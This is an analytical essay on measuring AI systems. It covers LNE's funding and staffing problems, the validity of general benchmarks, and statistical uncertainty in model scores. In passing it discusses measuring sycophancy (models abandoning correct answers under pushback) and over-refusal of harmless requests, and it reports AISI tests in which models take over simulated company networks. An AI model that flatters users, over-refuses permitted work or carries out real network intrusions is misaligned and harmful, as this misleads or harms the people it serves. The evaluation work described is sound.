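INESIA's funding was to come from existing programmes under France 2030, the state's investment plan. The main one was a €36 million "grand challenge" on AI evaluation, none of which had been spent, according to de Mercey and Pillet's September 2025 report. A year later, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, also under France 2030. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) does not say whether the money comes from the €36 million, or whether LNE will receive any of it. The programme has the same name as the one LNE and Inria announced in their 2024 agreement. If it is the same one, it took 28 months to launch.

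LNE's own AI budget is much smaller. De Mercey and Pillet report that its research on AI evaluation brought in €1.153 million in 2024, through 19 contracts. That was €120,000 more than in 2023, but little more than half of what LNE earns each year from checking breathalysers. The contracts averaged about €61,000 each.

Commercial work has not made up the difference. Some public contracts ended in 2024 and LNE couldn't replace them. It acknowledged to the inspectors that the business it expected had not appeared and that its requests for AI work came more from public authorities. De Mercey and Pillet attribute part of the problem to uncertainty about the AI Act, especially among smaller companies. Companies have little reason to pay for a test before they know which rules they must meet. In early 2026, an industry association was pressing to delay the Act's duties on high-risk systems because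 the technical standards would not be ready, LeMagIT reported. The EU postponed those duties in July.

LNE can't easily pay for a large programme itself. The state's annual grant for metrology lost nearly 20% of its value to inflation between 2014 and 2024, and the government cut it again in 2025, to €22.3 million. LNE therefore prefers research for which someone else pays at least half, and it has concentrated on fields with state programmes, such as AI and quantum technology. This makes sense financially, but it means the content of LNE's AI research depends heavily on the priorities of France 2030 and the EU. The year without a roadmap was a bigger problem for LNE than it would have been for a laboratory with its own money for language models.

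Budget pressure has also reduced LNE's work on technical standards. Its experts spent 7,585 hours on standards committees in 2024, below the target of 11,000, and the new target is 7,000. LNE has withdrawn from committees on toys, tobacco and fire resistance but stayed on those for AI. That seems a good choice, since standards will influence how companies show that they comply with the AI Act.

LNE's largest investments in AI testing have been in platforms mainly for robots and other physical devices. De Mercey and Pillet nevertheless present these platforms, called LE.IA, as part of LNE's effort to become a trusted third party for generative AI. LE.IA Immersion cost about €1.5 million, roughly half of it from EU testing programmes, and a planned third platform will have a climatic chamber and cameras that track a robot's movements. These platforms will help LNE test a walking robot, but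 testing a chatbot requires computing power and people who can write and mark difficult questions.

Hiring those people may be harder than buying the computers. De Mercey and Pillet consider recruiting and keeping skilled staff to be LNE's main management problem. The state limits how fast LNE's average pay can rise. LNE had asked several times for an exemption but had not received one by the time of the inspection. AI companies hire from the same small group of specialists and have no such limit.

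## The conceptual argument: can a general ability be defined well enough to measure?

More money and staff would not help LNE much if nobody could say what a test of a general-purpose model measures. In her talk on metrology and AI, Delaborde acknowledged that many people regard AI evaluation as empirical and subjective, with uncertainties that accumulate unchecked. Language models make only some of her questions harder to answer.

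### Delaborde's questions for a language model

The usual result of a language-model test is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. This works as a unit if the measurand is the share of those particular questions the model gets right, but not if it is reasoning ability, because 70% on hard puzzles takes more ability than 70% on easy ones. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) lists four types of measurement scale. A nominal scale only names categories, an ordinal scale ranks them, an interval scale also has equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, like metres. As a measure of ability, a percentage is probably only ordinal, since nobody knows whether going from 50% to 60% takes as much extra ability as going from 85% to 95%. Some researchers instead use the time a skilled person needs to do a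 task, which at least has a real unit.

On traceability, Delaborde asked which reference methods to use for so many systems, applications and contexts. A laboratory can document a language-model test down to the version of the scoring software, and a second laboratory can rerun it. But a thermometer is calibrated against a more accurate thermometer, and no test of reasoning has the status of a reference for calibrating other tests.

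Reference values exist for some of the tasks a language model does. A sum has one right answer, and a program either passes or fails its checks, although the answer key and the checks can be wrong. Other tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, have no reference value.

Testers know many of the influence factors, including the wording of the instructions, typing errors, the language and the required answer format, but nobody has a complete list. The operating domain is clear only once somebody has decided what to use the model for. A bank can describe the customer emails it uses a model to sort, but a company that releases a chatbot to the public can't describe what people will ask it.

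Delaborde also asked whether to rely on formal proof or on tests. For a language model, evaluators have to rely mostly on tests, because a proof requires an exact specification of a good answer, and for most requests nobody can write one.

So most of her questions have a decent answer once someone has fixed the task, and a poor one for "the model in general".

### The sceptical argument

Fort (2025), in *Enjeux éthiques des grands modèles de langue*, makes a historical case against general tests. Her example of a sound evaluation is MUC, a series of competitions between 1987 and 1997 in which programs extracted information from texts. Each competition had one task, one format, one reference and one metric. She compares language models to Swiss army knives because people can adapt the same model to hold a conversation, write code or label the verbs in a sentence. Users also invent uses that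 a manufacturer's tests don't cover. Fort notes that some people use a hairdryer to separate glued PVC pipes, which a test of drying time would not measure.

She also shows how vague a claim about a general system can be. The developers of m2m100, a translation model, say it covers 100 languages, including Breton. When given a Breton sentence describing a language as a world in which its speaker lives and struggles, the model produced French nonsense about a man who had left the sunset. The developers' claim doesn't define "covers", so it is unclear whether Breton qualifies.

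Babonnaud (2024), in *Vers une conceptualisation du micro-benchmarking pour l'évaluation des LLM*, bases the argument on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. A test of image description would have poor validity if all its pictures were of giraffes. More varied pictures would fix that, but the broader the ability being tested, the harder it is to include enough variety. Babonnaud's main example is GLUE, a 2018 benchmark (a set of test items with a scoring rule) built to assess natural language understanding. It combines nine datasets on seven kinds of task. Understanding language draws on many skills, as well as common sense and knowledge of the world, so seven kinds of task can't cover it.

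Fort's historical premise is only partly right, because a narrow task makes a good definition easier to write but doesn't guarantee one. LNE's translation campaigns and NIST's series on news topics also had narrow tasks, yet the former had problems with the reference answers and the latter with the definitions.

Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but this is a weaker objection to measuring its abilities than it seems. A calibration laboratory cannot foresee every use of a thermometer either, so it states the range it tested and makes no claims beyond it.

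Babonnaud's premise about generality is much stronger, but it concerns how general the claim is, and a general-purpose model can be evaluated with a narrow claim. A laboratory can give even the most versatile model 500 French calls for tenders and count the deadlines it extracts correctly. That measurand is about as narrow as a word error rate. The problem arises when someone reports the result as a measure of "document understanding".

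### How often benchmark designers define what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers define and measure abilities. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, from 2018 or 2020 (depending on the conference) to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the concept, task, metric and claims.

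Of the papers, 78.2% defined the concept they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. The reviewers also found that 61.2% treated their concept as a composite of several abilities, so a single score can hide a strength in one and a weakness in another.

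Items were often poorly chosen as well. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is poor evidence of how it would handle harder ones. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers. Leaving out the uncertainty in the speech-recognition example would mean publishing the 7.0% without the ±1.1.

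Bean and colleagues also discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that a computer marks by exact match. Its creators said the problems need only basic arithmetic and are useful for studying informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics. They are less comfortable with using the same items and scores to measure logical reasoning, because solving the problems also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic.

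When second reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers for the review, their agreement with the first reviewers averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is only moderate, and reviewers seem especially likely to differ over a label like "contested". The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some influential ones. I would not treat 47.8% as precise, but the general finding would hold even if that figure had a fairly large error.

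### Borrowing from social science

Social scientists have spent decades measuring contested concepts such as democracy and ideology. Wallach and colleagues, in *Position* (2025), argue that evaluators of generative AI face the same kind of problem and should use the same method, which has four levels. The background concept is the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from among them. The instrument is the set of items and scoring rules, and applying it to a model produces the fourth level, the measurements. Researchers then check whether the measurements behave as the definition implies and revise the earlier levels if necessary.

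Take sycophancy. The background concept includes agreeing with a user's mistakes, praising poor work and avoiding bad news. A laboratory might systematise one part of it as "abandoning a correct answer because the user objects, without giving any new evidence". For an instrument, it could ask 500 factual questions, reply "I don't think that's right" to every correct answer, and count how often the model changes its mind. Suppose two models give these results:

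| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers, out of 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Correct answers abandoned after the objection | 60 | 50 |
| Abandoned, as a share of all questions | 12% | 10% |
| Abandoned, as a share of correct answers | 15% | 20% |

Model A is more sycophantic by the third row and model B by the fourth. The fourth fits the definition better, since a model can only abandon correct answers that it gave. But model B gave fewer correct answers, so a larger share of them may have been lucky guesses, and abandoning a guess isn't sycophancy. The laboratory could repeat the test with a neutral "Please check your answer" in place of the objection. If model A then abandons 5% of its correct answers and model B 12%, the objection itself accounts for 10 percentage points in model A and 8 in model B, which again makes model A the more sycophantic.

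All three calculations are easy to reproduce, and two laboratories could agree to a decimal place on any of them. But if they wrote only "sycophancy" in their protocols, they could choose different calculations and disagree about which model is more sycophantic.

The systematised concept helps specify what is being measured, as the temperature does in "the length of the rod at 20 °C". Some quantities in metrology are even defined mostly by a procedure. In a Rockwell hardness test, a machine presses a point of a set shape into a metal with a set force and measures how deep it goes. Steel buyers know how to interpret the result, though it doesn't capture everything people mean by "hard". "Abandonment after a one-sentence objection" could become a quantity of this kind. To find out whether it is related to a model's tendency to praise bad poems, the laboratory would have to test that tendency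 too.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), including Wallach, did this on a large scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should be more alike than those of a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The team dropped eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared the rankings on the other 48.

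Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two tests' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. A buyer looking for the "least biased" model could get a different answer from each test.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. They agreed with one another, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. The team confirmed this by predicting whether a model would get each item right, first from a single ability shared by two benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from each other at least as much as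 from knowledge benchmarks.

This result shows that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence for reasoning in particular, but not that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, which could produce the correlation here. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for this.

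The method can separate concepts when the tests measure different things. Over-refusal benchmarks count how often a model turns down harmless requests, and models that do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on these. For such pairs, modeling the abilities separately raised the AUC by 0.062.

A shared scoring format, with a language model as the judge, predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings were better than a shared concept did. In metrological terms, the method of measurement is an influence quantity, and here it affected the rankings more than the concept being measured did.

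Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the model is told only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

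Safety tests may also agree only weakly because "bias" covers several unrelated tendencies, each of which a test could measure well. In that case the problem would be the use of one word for all of them rather than the tests themselves, and the laboratory would again have to define something narrower.

### Scales for general abilities

The strongest reply to the sceptics is to build general scales and test whether they predict anything. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. The approach rests on a bold premise, stated in the *ADELE technical blog*, that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of shared capabilities.

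The team wrote 18 rubrics, each describing a demand a test item can place on whoever answers it. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowing might get a 4 for modelling minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

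GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. Agreement between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The next step is to turn a model's answers into abilities. For each demand, the team keeps only the items on which no other demand is higher, works out the model's success rate at each level, and fits a falling curve:

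$$P(\text{success at level } l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,a(l-\theta)}}.$$

Here $a$ sets how steeply success falls, and the ability $\theta$ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences.

The advantage of this measure over a percentage is that it doesn't depend on how many items the test has at each level. Llama's average score on the items behind that curve was 62%. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. Unlike the results of many statistical methods from psychology, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models the team tested. But it is robust only to changes in the mix of levels. If someone replaced the level 5 items with others that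 GPT-4o also rated 5 but that models found harder, the curve would move.

The abilities also differed in ways one would not expect from the rankings in Desai and colleagues' study. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Reasoning scores were higher in models that work through a problem step by step before answering, even fairly small ones. Testers can therefore distinguish knowledge from reasoning if they include the right models and keep track of what each item demands.

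Zhou and colleagues then used the demands to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly. They compared this method with two predictors that worked from the question's text. One used a standard numerical summary of the words, and the other was a language model trained for the task. The table gives the average AUC over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
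|---|---|---|---|
| The item's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The demands predicted success no better than the trained model on familiar tasks, but they predicted it better on unfamiliar ones. A model's average score, the figure on most leaderboards, has an AUC of 0.5 for predicting success on individual items because it assigns every item the same chance of success.

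This is evidence that the scales capture something general, but the predictions are less accurate than a metrologist would want. At an AUC of 0.75, they rank a failed item above a solved one a quarter of the time. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. That seems plausible, and the shortage would be a bigger problem with the much stronger models of 2026.

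The same shortage affects the models' ability scores. Some models score above 5, although the top category on the scale is "5 and above". Those scores come from extending the curve past the data. The battery also contains only text, with about 300 items for modelling minds and very few that resemble an agent's work.

The unit isn't settled either. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the rubrics aim for a ratio scale on which doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. Taken literally, that would keep a likely success above 50% at every level, because halving a positive number never makes it negative. The paper proposes a different definition based on the share $p$ of the world's population that could solve the item:

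$$L = -\log_B p.$$

If $B$ were 10, an item that one person in ten could solve would be at level 1, and an item that only one in a thousand could solve would be at level 3. This is much closer to a proper unit because it refers to something outside the test. But nobody has given the items to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers prompt a language model to help estimate the share of people who could solve each one. The reference value therefore depends on the same kind of system that the scale is supposed to measure.

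For LNE, the scales would be most useful for describing test items. They could help show how much a hospital's use of a model differs from a laboratory's test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that shared demand scales make items from very different benchmarks comparable. A laboratory could rate a sample of the hospital's requests and find, for instance, that a third of them need more medical knowledge than anything in its test. That would be a good reason not to rely on the score, even if the scales are too rough to determine what the score should have been.

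### Measuring many bounded tasks

When a benchmark doesn't match its stated target, Babonnaud says the designer can either add items until the benchmark covers the target or narrow the target to fit the items. He prefers to narrow the target, and calls the result a micro-benchmark. "Micro" refers to the scope of the task, so the dataset can still be large.

*Évaluation de la Robustesse des LLM* (Grina and Kalashnikova, 2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, built at the same consulting firm, Talan. The task is to extract key information from French calls for tenders, such as the client and the deadline. Each field has a correct answer, so a tester can count exact matches. The benchmark also provides for several influence quantities through altered versions of the documents. One version has typing errors in about 8% of the characters, others use paraphrases, and another is in English. If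 a model extracts the right deadline from the original but the wrong one from a paraphrase, the tester learns that wording may have affected the result, which a single score would have hidden.

This is close to LNE's usual work. The laboratory could report that a given version of a model extracted, say, 94% ± 2% of the deadlines from calls for tenders that French public bodies published in 2025. A town hall with the same kind of documents could use that result. The result wouldn't support a claim that the model "understands contracts", and a careful laboratory would state this in its report.

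The drawback is the number of tests. A laboratory that wanted to cover 20 types of document in five languages, with ten kinds of request for each, would have 1,000 bounded tasks. At 500 items per task, it would need 500,000 reference answers. Babonnaud recognises the problem and proposes prioritising tasks that are difficult, frequent and common to many people.

That order is sensible for companies choosing an office tool, but it would be a bad one for INESIA's work on systemic risks, because requests for help making a pathogen are rare and come from few people. A safety institute would have to rank tasks by the harm they could cause, which requires expert judgement before any measurement begins.

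Combining task scores into one overall score is also difficult. Suppose one model scores 90% on extraction and 60% on translation, while another scores 75% and 80%. An office that spends 70% of its time on extraction and 30% on translation should prefer the first model, by 81% to 76.5%. An office with the reverse proportions should prefer the second, by 78.5% to 69%. Both ways of averaging are legitimate, but neither measures general ability. A laboratory can calculate a meaningful overall score only for a stated mix of tasks, and nobody knows the mix in advance for a public chatbot.

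Bounded tests can also miss failures that arise when a model combines tasks. An agent that reads a tender, looks up suppliers and sends emails may do each step well in isolation and still send a confidential price to the wrong company. The laboratory can test the whole sequence as another task, but only if its staff anticipate it.

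## How much uncertainty a model's score carries

A laboratory that has narrowed its claim to a bounded task still has to say how far off its score might be. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are independent of one another, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points},$$

and the result is 80% ± 3.5 points at 95% confidence. Halving that interval would take 2,000 questions. A leaderboard that puts one model above another because of a one-point difference on a test of this size is ranking them largely by luck.

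The formula is in any introductory statistics book, but it covers only the simplest case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collects the standard statistical methods for harder cases and adapts them to language models. When it was published, AI developers were still reporting most of their scores without error bars.

### Grouped questions, repeated answers and paired models

Test questions often come in groups, much as the words in the speech-recognition test came from a limited number of speakers. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller's correction adds up the errors group by group. In a slightly simplified form, it is

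$$SE_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g D_g^2},$$

where $D_g$ is the sum, over the questions in group $g$, of each score minus the average score on the whole test. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, they add up to a large total instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. With Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it went only from 0.46 to 0.51. The format of a test is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. Anyone planning a new test should count passages as well as questions, a point that gave *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) its title.

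Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. If the laboratory asks each of $n$ questions $K$ times and averages the answers, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{V_q + V_a/K}{n},$$

where $V_q$ describes how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and $V_a$ is the random variation in its answers to the same question. Asking more often shrinks $V_a/K$ but does nothing to $V_q$.

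Miller advises against removing the variation between runs by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which most models allow and which makes the model give its most likely answer every time. The setting can also change the score. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across the test, so that it scores 67% on average. At temperature zero, it gets every question right where its chance was above one half and every other question wrong, so its score rises to 75%. The laboratory's result is then highly repeatable, but it applies to a setting the model's users may never choose.

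When two models take the same 500 questions, the laboratory can use the paired calculation from the translation example. Suppose an old model scores 80% and its successor 84%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4.0 ± 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. But if the old model alone missed 48 questions and the new model alone missed 28, the paired calculation narrows the interval to ±3.4 without any extra questions, and the improvement is fairly clear.

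### Accuracy on a fixed test and on the questions it stands for

Miller's formulas treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set, an assumption the tester doesn't always want to make. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the designer could have included. Evaluators often confuse the two.

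Both have the same best estimate, the average score, but their uncertainties can be very different. Take one of Miller's examples, in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. That makes $V_q$ equal to 1/12 and $V_a$ equal to 1/6. For 500 questions the standard errors, in points, are:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
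| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.3 |

With enough repeats, the laboratory can measure the model's accuracy on these 500 questions as precisely as it likes, but it can't get the uncertainty for the wider set of questions below 1.3 points without writing more questions. A developer checking whether an update has damaged a product on a fixed set of cases needs the middle column, and a hospital that will ask its own questions needs at least the right-hand one. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes this result for some of the models NIST tested.

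Keller and colleagues recommend a family of statistical models, generalized linear mixed models, that other fields have used for a long time. A simple version for this purpose is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \text{ability of the model} - \text{difficulty of the question},$$

with the difficulties following a bell curve. The team tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, and its intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of that curve, though the method also gives the tester some ways to check them.

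The method can also distinguish variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, had average scores of about 83%. One asks about simple tables of data and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, models tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong, and the questions differed a lot from one another. Models' answers to the same question varied more on the argument task. A laboratory with money for 1,000 more answers should spend it on new questions for the table task, but for the argument task it would gain a good deal from repeating the existing questions.

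Generalizing to "questions like them" relies on a formula that assumes random sampling, but the designers of most benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did not sample their questions at random. In most tests, the wider set of questions is hypothetical, something like "the questions the designers would have written with more time". The interval for generalized accuracy is still the better one to publish, but it doesn't apply to a hospital whose questions are of a different kind.

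### Ten attempts at one network

All the intervals so far, apart from those of the mixed models, use the normal approximation, which treats the possible errors in an average as a symmetrical bell curve. This works for tests with thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a position paper, objects that many of the tests people now care about are much smaller. A popular mathematics test has 15 problems. Good questions are expensive to produce, and a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and checked by attorneys cost an estimated $2 million.

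They simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each type of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, normal intervals labelled 95% did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The correction for grouped questions had the same trouble. In the extreme case a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the laboratory appears to be certain that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or, for simple right-or-wrong scores, the Wilson interval:

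$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

It moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, keeps both ends between 0 and 100%, and doesn't collapse after a perfect score.

This matters for some of the most consequential tests of general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

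The Wilson interval for 3 in 10 is about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31% to 83%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. That would be expensive, because each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

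The newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt, which gives more information than success or failure alone. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model 16. It's reasonable to think that the newer version is better, but 6 complete takeovers against 3 don't show that it is twice as good.

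For some purposes the wide interval hardly matters. One complete takeover is enough to show that the model can do it. If an attacker could try ten times without anybody noticing, a success rate of 30% would give a 97% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 11% would still give about 69%. Assuming that nobody notices favors the attacker, since AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

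Each of these intervals also applies only to the network tested. In NIST's terms, 3 successes in 10 attempts is an estimate of benchmark accuracy on a benchmark with one item. With a thousand attempts on the same network, AISI could measure the success rate there almost exactly, but a security officer still wouldn't know whether her own company's network is easier or harder. AISI has a sample of two networks for answering that question.

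### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list every known source of uncertainty in a table called a budget, express each as a standard uncertainty, and combine them. Here is an invented budget for the model that scored 80% on 500 questions.

| Source | How the laboratory might estimate it | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The formula above | 1.8 |
| Shifts between whole runs | Repeat the test on several days | 0.8 |
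| Wording of the prompt | Rewrite the instructions ten ways | 2.0 |
| Grader | Have people re-mark a sample | 1.0 |

If the sources are independent, their squares add:

$$u = \sqrt{1.8^2 + 0.8^2 + 2.0^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}.$$

The laboratory then multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The result is 80% ± 6 points, compared with ±3.5 points from the simple formula.

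The 1.8 already includes the random variation from taking a single answer to each question, so the 0.8 entered for runs should cover only additional variation, such as that caused by a change in the developer's service that affects every answer in a run. Otherwise the laboratory would count the same random variation twice.

A grader can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Under the GUM, a laboratory corrects such an error before stating the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the grader is another language model, and people check 100 wrong answers and find that it accepted ten. If it never rejects a right answer, an observed 80% corresponds to a true score of (0.80 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 77.8%, so the laboratory should lower the score by 2.2 points. The correction has a standard uncertainty of about 0.7 points because it depends on only 100 checked answers.

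An uncertainty budget is most useful for deciding where to spend money. An unlimited supply of new questions would only shrink the interval from ±6 to about ±4.7. Averaging over four prompt wordings would halve the prompt entry and shrink the interval to about ±4.8 without new questions. The laboratory could instead define the measurand as accuracy with one published prompt. That would remove the prompt entry and shrink the interval to ±4.4, but the result would no longer apply to anyone who words the request differently. The choice of measurand, like the choice between the micrometer and the rod, has a larger effect on the interval than doubling the number of questions.

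The ±6 interval also assumes that the errors are independent. A wording that leads the model to write longer answers may also raise its score with a grader that favours length, and a correlation of 0.5 between the wording and grader entries would widen the interval to ±6.6. In a paired comparison, errors from the wording and the grader partly cancel too, so ±6 would overstate the uncertainty about which model is better.

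### Human time as a unit

METR, a research nonprofit, has produced the best-known attempt at a unit for general ability, and its staff have published something close to a real uncertainty budget for it. The procedure is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a falling curve to its successes:

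$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. With a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, roughly what METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the curve gives a success rate of at least 80% only for tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

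The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

A time horizon is much easier to understand than a percentage, but equal increases in it don't always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For the AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore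 a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claims about how quickly horizons double depend on treating such steps as equal.

METR's scale has the weakest support at the top, where tasks are longest. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version take people eight hours or more, and that only five of those have measured human times. The rest have estimated times. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty interval was 2.3 times the score, down from 4.4 times with the older, smaller task set.

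In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then looked for other modelling choices that could change the estimates as much.

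| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, plausibly anything from 0 to 60% |

The 40% drop for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, came almost entirely from a handful of public tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop simply reflected how much a few tasks can affect a score.

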